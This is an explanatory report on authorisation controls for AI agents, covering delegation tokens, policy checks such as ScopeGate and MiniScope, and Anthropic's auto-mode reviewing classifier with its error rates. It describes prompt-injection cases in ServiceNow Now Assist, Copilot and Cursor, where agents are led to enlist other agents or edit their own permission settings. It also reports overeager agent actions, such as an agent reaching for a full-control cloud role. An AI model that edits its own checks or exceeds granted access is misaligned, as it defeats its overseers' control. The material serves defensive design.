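Macaroons have practical drawbacks. Anyone who obtains one can use it within its caveats, and in the basic design only the service that issued it can verify it. Surapani and colleagues add that the service must be able to interpret the caveats. A payments service can check that a request is for a particular invoice, but it can't check a caveat such as "only if the colleague would want this".

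A more basic limit is that macaroons guarantee only that authority cannot grow. An assistant misled by a supplier's email could pass its macaroon to the subagent without adding any caveats. It would be safer for the host, which the email can't mislead, to add the important caveats before the assistant reads the email.

Surapani and colleagues report that several newer proposals adapt these ideas for agents, including one that combines identity, narrowed authority and a record of handovers in a single chain of tokens. They describe the agreement among these proposals as an intuition that a few early sources share, not yet a settled consensus.

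### What four agent systems were missing

*Delegation Without Trust*, the gap analysis of 31 August 2026 that found no built-in authorisation in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, also examined how these frameworks and the Model Context Protocol's rules handle delegation. Its standard is that an agent must not be able to exceed the authority delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

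The paper derives eight requirements from this standard. Three are most relevant to handovers: every agent's authority must be traceable to a person's grant, each delegation can only narrow that authority, and software outside the model must enforce the limits. The other five concern binding credentials to their holders, keeping them short-lived, replacing keys, revoking authority and recording what happened.

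The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. The protocol's rules fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met several others. The paper's two tables differ on some of these partial scores, including revocation and record-keeping, but attenuation is unmet in both.

The comparison also covers nine standards and types of credential, and none of them meets every requirement alone. Macaroons, for example, provide attenuation but don't replace keys automatically, while another standard replaces keys but has no attenuation. The paper therefore introduces a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools. At each handover, the broker issues a new short-lived token that has narrower permissions than the old one and works only for the agent receiving it.

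A test of the broker simulated 2,000 handovers in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents shared one broad credential, a compromised subagent could perform all 8,100 in every handover. With the broker, it could perform exactly the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5.

The size of this difference isn't very informative because, as the authors acknowledge, it depends on how large they made the environment and how small they made the tasks. The useful finding is that a compromised subagent's reach no longer grows with the size of the system. The test didn't use a live model, and the authors hadn't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks. The test also took the assigned tasks as given. If the assistant had already been misled into assigning the subagent a payment within the assistant's own authority, the broker would correctly issue a token for it.

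A broker works only if someone can make every agent use it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation deploying agents controls fewer of the safeguards in each successive type. For instance, the office can narrow its own subagent's permissions, but if it hands payment work to its bank's agent, it can narrow only the credential it passes on and must depend on the bank for the other safeguards.

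### Checks when work is handed over and returned

In Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code, a reviewing model blocks actions that the user hasn't authorised. The mode also covers handovers to subagents. Once an agent has started a subagent, the user's authorisation is harder to judge, because the main agent's instruction appears where a user's message normally would and the task looks fully authorised.

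Suppose Ana asks for a list of overdue invoices and the assistant instructs the finance subagent to pay five of them. A reviewer that sees only the subagent's conversation would find nothing wrong, because the five payments match the instruction. Only a reviewer that sees both Ana's message and the assistant's instruction can tell that the two don't match.

Anthropic therefore runs a check when the agent delegates, while the instruction is still recognisable as the agent's choice. This check can block the handover. The same review then applies to the subagent's own actions as it works.

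Another check runs when the subagent finishes, because something it read may have misled it. The reviewing model checks the subagent's full history of actions. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but still passes them to the main agent. This keeps the useful part of the work and partly covers the gap that Felt and colleagues left for replies. But a warning helps only if the main agent acts on it, and it comes too late to stop anything the subagent has already done, such as sending money. The reviewing model also misses some dangerous actions.

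The delegation check would not be enough for the office, because it compares the task only with what the user wanted. If Ana plainly asks for a payment, the assistant's instruction to the subagent matches her request, so the check would not block it. Claude Code usually works for one person on their own computer and accounts, so it makes sense to focus on what that person wants. An assistant that serves people with different permissions also has to check what each of them is allowed to do.

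### Agents that could enlist other agents

ServiceNow's Now Assist is an AI platform that companies use to automate work such as running a help desk. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that researchers at the security company AppOmni had found a way for one Now Assist agent to lead another into harmful actions. Text that an outsider had placed in a record could lead an agent with a harmless job to enlist a more powerful agent, which could then change records, copy sensitive data or send emails. This could happen even with the platform's protections against prompt injection turned on. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* also covers the finding. Both reports rely on AppOmni's research and trace the risk to default settings, and The Hacker News mentions no customer who was harmed.

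By default, the platform put agents in the same team and made each one discoverable by the others once it was published. The agents ran with the permissions of the user who started the interaction, unless the customer configured them otherwise. The person who wrote the planted text might have had far fewer permissions, but that did not affect what the agents were allowed to do.

Running agents with the user's permissions is sensible in many ways, and it would stop Ana from getting a payment through the assistant. It even satisfies attenuation relative to the user, since no agent could do anything the user couldn't. But it violates attenuation relative to the task, because an agent asked only to read a record could bring in another that was free to change it. No check limited the enlisted agent to what the original task required.

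ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended, and updated its documentation to describe the risks of these settings more clearly. AppOmni's Aaron Costello also called the behaviour expected under the default options, but he and ServiceNow differ on whether those defaults are acceptable. Costello's concern seems reasonable, because clearer documentation helps only the customers who read it. He found the settings easy to overlook, and customers who overlook them get the riskier arrangement.

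The Hacker News lists several precautions that customers can take. They can require supervision for powerful agents, turn off a setting that lets agents override that supervision, divide agents into teams by duty, and watch for unusual behaviour. Separate teams come closest to attenuation, because an agent that reads outside text then has no powerful agent on its team to delegate to. All of these precautions except monitoring depend on the platform's configuration, so they stop protecting the customer if a person or program with access to that configuration removes them.

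## Changes to settings and to the rules themselves

An agent's configuration often contains the rules that limit the agent, so editing it can let the agent take a privileged action without requesting one. Suppose the accounts office requires a colleague's approval for every payment, and the assistant's settings file records that requirement. If the assistant deletes that line, its next payment goes through without approval.

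The edit may look harmless. The assistant could use the same file-writing tool to save a summary of the month's invoices, so a review based on the requester and the tool name would treat the edit and the summary the same way. Even a reviewer who reads the arguments sees only a small change to a text file, with no amount or payee.

The effect also comes later. A supplier's email could lead the assistant to make the edit on Monday, and an unapproved payment might go out on Thursday, in a conversation that never included the email. Anyone investigating the payment would find an ordinary request and a rule that permitted it. Closing Monday's conversation wouldn't prevent the payment, because the edit stays in the file.

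Checking every action at the moment of use, as complete mediation requires, doesn't catch this kind of rule change. On Monday the rules let the assistant write files, and on Thursday they let it pay without approval, so both checks are correct under the rules in force at the time. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, distinguish a guarantee about each decision from a guarantee about a sequence of decisions. They found that several agent systems gave only the first, because a party whose job was to answer approval requests could also change the rules for later requests.

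### Effective authority

A principal's effective authority is what it may do under the current rules plus what it may allow itself to do by changing them. Its total authority also includes anything it can get others to do.

| | Invoices | Payments service | Settings file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read | none | none |
| The assistant | read | pay with approval | write |
| The assistant, after editing its settings | read | pay | write |

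Someone auditing payments would probably look only at the payments column, where the assistant appears to need a colleague's approval. But the assistant can in effect pay alone, because it has write access to the settings file and one edit there would remove the approval requirement.

Ana can't edit the settings file, but she can ask the assistant to edit it, and a supplier might be able to do the same by email. If the office removes the assistant's write access to the file, the action in the last row of the table is no longer possible, and the row above it accurately describes what the assistant can do with payments.

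The chain may be longer in a bigger system. For example, an assistant might be unable to edit the settings file but able to edit a script that an administrator's program runs every night, and that program can edit the settings. Saltzer and Schroeder followed a chain of this kind for their user O'Hara. It would be convenient to have a program that followed every chain in any system and listed the rights each party could end up with.

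### Whether a right can spread

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no such program can exist. In their model, an access matrix changes only through a fixed list of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, the command carries out some basic operations, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject (a row) or an object (a column). The assistant's edit would be this command:

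if *write* is in (assistant, settings file) and *pay with approval* is in (assistant, payments service),

then enter *pay* into (assistant, payments service).

A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many leaks are proper, such as an owner sharing a file, so Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting from the matrix the trusted people who could grant the right but won't, before testing for safety. The office would delete the colleagues who manage the settings, then check whether *pay* could still appear in a new cell, which the command above makes possible.

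The proof that no general procedure can answer this question uses an access matrix that behaves like a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. The machine works on a long tape divided into cells. Each subject in the matrix represents one cell, and its rights over itself record the cell's symbol. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Commands change these rights exactly as the machine would change its tape, and create a new subject when the machine needs another cell. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can predict every leak. This is true even of one fixed list of commands, for which no procedure gives the correct answer for every starting matrix.

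This is less discouraging than it sounds, because it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues also found restricted kinds of system in which a procedure always works. One is a system whose commands each carry out a single basic operation. No command can then create an object and also hand out rights to it, which puts a limit on how long the shortest leak can be. With g kinds of right, s subjects and o objects at the start, at most

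g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1

commands need to come before the one that leaks. The office's matrix has four kinds of right, two subjects and five objects (subjects count as objects too), so the limit is 73 commands. A computer can check that easily. But the restriction excludes most real systems, where creating a file and becoming its owner is normally one step.

Safety is also decidable if nobody can create new subjects or objects, though in the worst case the time required probably grows exponentially with the size of the system. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for which the time grows only in proportion to the system's size. Minsky and Sandhu later explored the boundary between decidable and undecidable systems. The main result still stands, although *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) reports that Tripunitara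 and Li have since cleared up ambiguities in the 1976 definitions and corrected errors in several well-known proofs.

*Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes methods that search for a sequence of commands leading to a leak. Even for an unrestricted system, a thorough enough search will eventually find a leak if one exists. An unsuccessful search doesn't show that the system is safe, so an organisation can use such a tool to find mistakes in its rules but not to certify the rules.

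*SoK* (2025) proves a related result for AI agents, that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions whatever input it receives. This limits how well agents can be predicted, but the payments service can still refuse an unauthorised call without having predicted it, provided the agent can't change the permissions the service checks.

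Designers can choose a system in which it is easy to tell whether an agent could reach a privileged action through a series of rule changes. If only a few named people can change the rules, and no agent can write to the files that contain them, no such series is available to an agent.

### An agent that can edit its own permissions

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a flaw of this kind in 2025. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* traces it to the agent's ability to change a project's settings file and so turn off the approval requirement for its own actions. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 but classifies it only as command injection, which doesn't show which check was missing.

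GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that VS Code, the Microsoft editor in which Copilot runs, saved each of the agent's edits before asking users whether to keep or undo it. A changed setting could therefore take effect before the user had a chance to reject it. This design was reasonable for ordinary source code, which usually does nothing until somebody runs it.

To fix the flaw, VS Code stopped the agent from editing files outside the project. GitHub also announced that edits to sensitive files, such as configuration files, would require confirmation. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) also covers Visual Studio, a separate Microsoft product, and lists version 17.14.12 as the first Visual Studio version without the flaw.

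A check on edits also has to cover other ways of getting the same result. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135*, Cursor, another AI code editor, required approval to edit certain sensitive settings files but not to create them, so projects without such a file were less protected. Version 1.3.9 fixed this.

### Approvals that outlast what the user approved

Even if an agent can't change its own settings, someone else may be able to change them after the user has approved them. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) records such a fault in the editor Cursor. Cursor asked users to approve an MCP server's configuration, but versions up to 1.2.4 didn't ask again if the configuration changed. In effect, the approval applied to the entry's name instead of its contents. Another person with permission to edit a shared project's files could therefore replace the configuration a colleague had approved.

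Check Point Research, part of a security company, reported the fault on 16 July 2025, and version 1.3 fixed it on 29 July. In the researchers' tests of the fix, any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval request.

Software can tie an approval to a specific configuration by storing a digest of the configuration with the approval. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different digest. Surapani and colleagues likewise propose tying an agent's authorisation to a digest of its configuration, so that any change requires a new decision.

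A tool can also change while the configuration stays the same. Suppose the office connects its assistant to an outside bookkeeping service. The configuration file may contain little more than the service's web address, while the service supplies the tools' names and descriptions when the assistant connects. If the service rewrites a description, the digest of the file won't change. The host could store a second digest of every tool's name, description and expected arguments, and ask for approval again when it changes.

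Even this check detects only changes to the information the service sends its clients. The company behind the service could change the program that runs when the assistant calls a tool without changing the tool's description. For example, a tool that files invoices could start forwarding copies to someone else. If the tool runs on the office's own computers, the office can rule this out by installing a version that doesn't update automatically, though it then has to install security fixes itself. If the tool runs on another company's computers, the office has to trust that company or limit what it sends to the tool.

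The agent may change too. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's model, prompt, memory and learned skills, among other things, may change after an organisation authorises it. The paper adds that authority can become inappropriate even if the agent stays the same, for example because the risks around it have changed, and concludes that fixed permissions suit autonomous systems poorly. This seems right, but an organisation that withdrew every permission after every update might spend most of its time restoring them. Repeating the approval for a few serious permissions, such as payments, and letting the others carry over would be more practical.

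### Rules that users widen themselves

Users also loosen the rules on their own, without an attacker or a misled agent. Claude Code lets them write allow-rules, which name commands that the agent may run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. (A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system.)

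Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so permission to run one is close to permission to run anything. The announcement doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule permitted almost any command in the first case, and just under half did in the second.

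Other figures suggest the same habit. About 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Most of these users probably just wanted fewer interruptions.

An interpreter rule covers one program, but code run in that program can often edit files, including settings files. Unless something else protects those files, a user who added the rule to avoid approving small scripts has also let the agent change its own rules, perhaps without realizing it.

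Software can also widen a rule on the user's behalf. Suppose a colleague approves a €40 payment for stationery and chooses "always allow". The office's software might save a rule for that exact payment, for payments to that shop, or for all payments. Fei and colleagues prove that saving such answers can't override an existing prohibition if the software saves only the action it asked about, or if every prohibition outranks the saved rule. A system that saves broad rules and gives the newest rule priority lacks this guarantee.

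Claude Code's automatic mode sets aside a user's broad allow-rules but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for running a project's tests. Allow-rules normally apply before an action reaches the reviewing model, and any action they permit runs without the model's review. A broad rule, such as one for an interpreter, would therefore exempt the commands that Anthropic considers most capable of causing damage.

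The mode doesn't change the settings file, so the broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Although the mode overrides what the user wrote, the user loses little, because they wrote the rule to avoid being interrupted and the reviewing model usually doesn't interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete.

### Keeping settings out of an agent's reach

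Claude Code protects certain files and folders. In manual mode, the user has to approve any attempt by the agent to write to them. In automatic mode, the attempt goes to the reviewing model, which by default blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings, among other things. An allow-rule in a settings file can't approve writes to protected files and folders in advance, because a user could then write one rule that let the agent write all the others.

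The protected list covers much more than the agent's own settings, including configuration files for code editors, version control and the shell. These files matter because other programs act on them, often without asking for approval. Google Cloud similarly says that a coding agent's behaviour can depend on a project's files, written instructions and extensions as well as on the agent's settings.

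This kind of protection interrupts users even when they want help with configuration. Claude Code lets the user allow edits to its settings folder for the rest of a session, which reduces interruptions but removes the protection for that time. Its mode that skips permission checks doesn't protect these files at all. Somebody also has to update the list of protected files as new tools add configuration files.

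Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that its approval step for sensitive files covers only supported edits. Commands and other tools may still be able to change the same files, and modes that approve actions automatically may skip the step. A sandbox, where the operating system limits the files a program can reach, is a stronger barrier because it doesn't depend on recognising a particular kind of edit. But Anthropic notes that each new thing an agent needs to do may require more sandbox configuration, and that tasks needing wider access to the network or the computer break the isolation.

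Despite these drawbacks, a settings file is a better place for a prohibition than a conversation. If a user tells Claude Code not to do something, the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block the action, but the software doesn't store it as a rule. The instruction may disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

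### Rules that only an administrator can change

An organisation can also put its most important rules where neither the agent nor ordinary users can edit them. Claude Code's managed settings let an administrator disable, for all users, the mode that skips permission checks. This keeps users from loosening those rules themselves, which protecting a file from the agent doesn't do. In tests by Fei and colleagues, rules in the administrator's settings stayed in force when rules in a user's own settings did not.

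Central rules reduce flexibility, because an administrator who doesn't know a project well may forbid something it needs, and its staff then have to wait for an exception. The rules also apply only where the software enforces them. Microsoft notes that the Claude and Codex agents available in VS Code can't enforce the controls an organisation has set for Copilot. VS Code therefore disables these agents where such controls apply, unless an administrator permits them, and the agents still don't follow the controls if permitted.

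Moving control of the rules to an administrator also makes the administrator's account more valuable. If an agent helps with administration, the access it grants needs review like any other privileged action. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewing model caught the mismatch. Checking only whether the agent could assign roles would have let the action through.

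Some older systems limit what administrators can grant. Fei and colleagues point out that Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, lets users create a role only with permissions they already hold. This applies attenuation to rule changes. It would stop an agent with modest permissions from creating a powerful role, but it would not stop an agent that already had full control. SELinux, a security system for Linux, supports rules that prevent anyone from adding certain permissions to the policy.

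### Letting other parties change some of the rules

Many organisations won't want to send every change through an administrator. For example, a security plugin may need to add prohibitions and later remove those it no longer needs. Fei and colleagues worked out how much change a system can safely allow without an administrator.

They write M(R) for the set of actions that a policy R denies. If the owner starts with the policy R₀, the owner's prohibitions survive as long as every later policy R satisfies

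M(R) ⊇ M(R₀).

Everything the owner denied at the start must stay denied. To protect approval requirements too, a system can rank the possible outcomes from least to most strict: allowing an action, asking someone, and refusing it. It then accepts a change only if it makes no action's outcome less strict. Under this test, the assistant could not delete the line that requires approval for payments, but it could require a second approval.

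Which other changes a system can accept depends on whether it records who wrote each rule. If it doesn't, it has to treat every prohibition as possibly the owner's, so it can accept only changes that keep every currently denied action denied. The security plugin then can't undo its own prohibitions. If the system does record authors, each party can safely remove the rules it wrote, provided it can't alter the record. Fei and colleagues prove that no safe system with the same information can be more permissive. Their analysis correctly predicted whether the owner's restrictions survived in thirteen designs from ten agent systems.

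Deleting a prohibition is a way of granting permission, but it is easy to miss because it looks less dangerous than adding a permission. Adding a permission can also affect other parts of the system, such as a sandbox that uses the same rules to decide which websites a program may contact. A safe check must therefore consider everything that relies on the rules.

The proposed limits seem to disrupt existing software very little. Of 2,227 plugins the researchers collected from a marketplace, only two sent changes to the rules along with their answers, and both would keep working under the limits. Recording who wrote each rule also lets the system delete a plugin's rules when a user removes it, without deleting identical rules the user wrote.

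### Asking again after a change

Renewed approval is useful for settings that have to change often, such as the list of tools a project uses. Its main drawback is the number of requests. Cursor's repaired version asks again even after someone adds a space. Ignoring such harmless changes would avoid some requests, but the software would have to recognise them reliably. Comparing digests is cruder but leaves less room for error.

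VS Code, by contrast, can start the tool servers in a project's configuration without a separate request once the user has declared the project folder trustworthy. This is convenient for people who work on their own projects, but in a shared project the user is also trusting whoever edits the configuration. Microsoft advises users to review the configuration files, including other people's changes, before trusting a project.

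More approval requests don't help if people can't understand them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) says that "An approval a principal cannot parse is not an approval", and gives the example of permission requests on phones, where people stopped understanding what they were approving long before they stopped paying attention. If the office's software displays a whole settings file, a colleague may well approve it without noticing that one line is missing. A message that payments will no longer need approval would be much harder to miss, but the software can show it only if it can work out what the edit would do.

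## Checking the action itself

Software can work out the effect of a payment more easily than the effect of an edit to a settings file, because a payment call includes the account and the amount. The office can write rules about both and refuse any call that breaks them. A command that runs a program is harder to judge, since the call may contain little more than the program's name.

### Where the decision happens

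Security engineers split this kind of check into two parts. A policy decision point determines whether a proposed action is allowed, and a policy enforcement point then lets it through or blocks it. In an agent system, both belong between the model and the tools, so that they run after the model writes a call and before the call has any effect. Mellafe Zuvic, who found no such check by default in three agent frameworks, says it could run inside the application, in a small separate program on the same machine, or in a central gateway for all tool traffic. Any of these will work if every call with real effects has to pass through it.

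The check has to be outside the model because a supplier's email can mislead the model. The email could lead the model to write a different account number in a call, but it can't change the office's list of approved accounts if the model can't edit that list. If the office asked the model whether the new account was acceptable, the same email could also influence the answer.

Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the rules come from a model's output, even indirectly or in advance. Suppose the office had the assistant compile the list of approved accounts from old invoices. One forged invoice could put a thief's account on the list, and the check would then approve every payment to it. A clerk who copied the number from that invoice would make the same mistake, so the office needs a source for account numbers that suppliers' emails can't alter.

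### One payment through ScopeGate

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's implementation of such a check. It contains no language model. Suppose Ana's assistant proposes to pay €400 to a stationery supplier. ScopeGate runs these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. **The tool is listed.** The office's policy must name the payments tool. A tool that nobody listed fails here, as does a misspelt name.
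2. **The values are allowed.** The account must be on the list of approved accounts. If an email has led the assistant to substitute another account, the call fails here.
3. **The amount is within the limit.** The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling. With a ceiling of €1,000, the €400 payment passes.
4. **The call has protection against repeats.** The application must supply an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payments service recognise a second copy of the same request. Otherwise an agent stuck in a loop might pay one invoice many times.
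5. **Otherwise, deny.** Only a call that passes every check goes ahead. If the check itself runs into an error, ScopeGate refuses the call.

The order of the checks matters less than the rule that the system should allow a call only after confirming that it is acceptable. An early prototype refused amounts above the ceiling and allowed everything else. That included the special value "not a number" (NaN), which never compares as greater than anything. The repaired version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number within the range.

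ScopeGate verifies that a repeat key exists, but the payments service still has to detect when a key is reused. No step in the published procedure depends on who prompted the call. If Ana asks the assistant to pay a genuine €400 invoice from an approved supplier, the payment passes all the checks, even though she isn't allowed to make payments. The office could prevent this by having the host load a separate policy for each person and leaving the payments tool out of Ana's.

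Some misdirected payments would also get through. An email might persuade the assistant to pay a false invoice from a supplier on the list, or to make several payments that each stay under the ceiling. The office would at least know in advance which accounts the money could reach.

### What the ScopeGate tests covered

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 fixed cases that ScopeGate should refuse, such as altered account names, wrong types of value and missing repeat keys. ScopeGate allowed none. In a second test, another language model proposed calls over 40 rounds and was told why each time ScopeGate refused one. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed, along with nine malformed proposals and two legitimate ones. In a separate test of ten legitimate calls, ScopeGate refused none.

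With only ten calls, a control that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still have about a one-in-ten chance of passing that test. Mellafe Zuvic also acknowledges that the payments were simulated, that only one model served as the attacker, and that the results depend on the cases chosen and the 40-round budget.

More attacks of the same kind would probably add little, though, because the control is so simple. It compares an account with a list, and anyone can read the rule and see what it will do. The list itself is more doubtful, since the tests supplied it ready-made. In a real office, most wrong refusals would probably happen because a supplier had just changed banks and the list still showed the old account.

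### Working out the permissions a task needs

Writing such a policy by hand takes time, and an office with dozens of tools may not know which permissions a task requires. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates these permissions. It starts with the public documentation of services such as Gmail and Slack, which lists the OAuth scopes that permit each operation. If one scope permits everything another does and more, MiniScope ranks it as broader.

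When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. Let x(v) be 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. It minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that, for every planned call, at least one selected scope permits it. The cost of a scope depends on how many operations it permits.

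Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than necessary. Suppose the assistant has to list invoices and look up a supplier. One scope covers the listing and permits 5 operations, another covers the lookup and permits 6 different ones, and a third covers both and permits 8. Choosing call by call would give the assistant the first two scopes, which permit 11 operations in total, instead of the third, which permits 8. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one suitable scope.

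The user then approves the scopes once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls that the approved scopes permit. An agent therefore can't submit a harmless plan, collect the credentials and use them for something else.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with asking language models to choose the scopes, using invented requests for ten real services. Leading commercial models chose the same scopes as MiniScope for 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20–34%. These figures measure how often the models agreed with its rule for minimizing permissions. More tellingly, six of the connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered to outside services requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for instance, requested scopes that permitted 50 operations, when scopes permitting 32 would have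 been enough.

Which scope counts as minimal depends on the cost model. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope relies on such a model to choose between scopes and leaves open whether the lowest-cost set is unique. Counting operations ignores how serious they are, so a scope for two kinds of deletion would count as smaller than one for ten kinds of reading. Developers can weight operations differently, but they then have to decide how much worse a deletion is than a read.

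For the accounts office, the bigger problem is that an ordinary OAuth scope can't single out one payment, a point Sharma, Jiang and colleagues also make in *PAuth*. MiniScope could keep the assistant out of the personnel files while it pays invoices. But if an email leads the assistant to change the account number, the call is still within the approved scope and goes through. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee, partly because users would tire of approving every recipient. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, users already had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. An office could use both systems, with MiniScope choosing the tools for a task and ScopeGate restricting the arguments.

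### A classifier that judges effects

Lists work for payments because the office knows most of its suppliers in advance, but a programmer can't list every command a coding agent may need. Claude Code's automatic mode instead uses a second language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, to judge the commands.

In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, actions fall into three tiers:

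- Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that a user's narrow allow-rules permit.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through the project's version history. The current documentation makes an exception for protected files such as the agent's own settings.
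- The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the start of a subagent.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it passes the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions need only the first stage, which keeps compute use down.

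The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect instead of the wording of the command. For example, if the agent writes a program and runs it, the classifier should consider what the program does. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources and interfering with shared systems.

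Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's explanations from the classifier, so instructions planted in a web page or file can't directly influence its decisions. The drawback is that the classifier may lack information about where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job using a number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

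When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user. After a wrong block, therefore, the agent usually has to retry only once.

### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Actions | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
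|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic chose to accept more risk in return for fewer interruptions. An organisation that handles payments might prefer more interruptions and less risk.

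The 17% is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed might be easier or harder for the classifier to catch.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It considers the mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

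### Why most examined misses concerned consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but then treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version that helped more than it hurt.

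Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently support this explanation in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran three coding agents, including Claude Code, on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and their permission checkers approved between 54% and 93% of them, depending on the product. But 132 of the 143 actions broke limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result. For instance, one task allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit.

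The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and resubmitted the recorded actions to the checkers. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no actions outside the scope in 384 runs.

It is debatable whether a checker has made a mistake when it approves something nobody told it was forbidden. A careful person with the same information might well have approved many of those actions. The benchmark leaves its requests vague on purpose, and the added sentences came from its answer key, so they were complete and correct, which users' own statements of their limits rarely will be. The rates therefore don't predict how often these products fail in ordinary use. But the comparison suggests that clearer permission may help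 more than a better model, since replacing the checkers' models with stronger ones didn't consistently reduce the misses.

Yang and colleagues also tested how withholding tool results affects the checker, using the same procedure with several models. Giving the checker those results didn't reduce misses overall when the request was vague, but it greatly reduced them when the request stated the scope. For jobs that the agent cancelled by number, the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%, because the earlier results showed who owned each job. The experiment didn't include planted text in the checker's inputs, the risk that leads Anthropic to leave the results out. One compromise is for trusted software to look up a few plain facts, such as a job's owner, and give the checker only those.

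Even a checker that detects missing authorisation may still approve the action. One of the three products rated both how well the request authorised an action and how risky the action was. When the scope was stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. The office presumably wants to refuse an unauthorised payment even when the amount is small.

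Claude Code now requires fairly specific consent before it lifts a block. According to the documentation, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. Some blocks stay in place even if the user consents.

### How people compare with the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people review permission requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no harmful effect.

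The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Using both on every command would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

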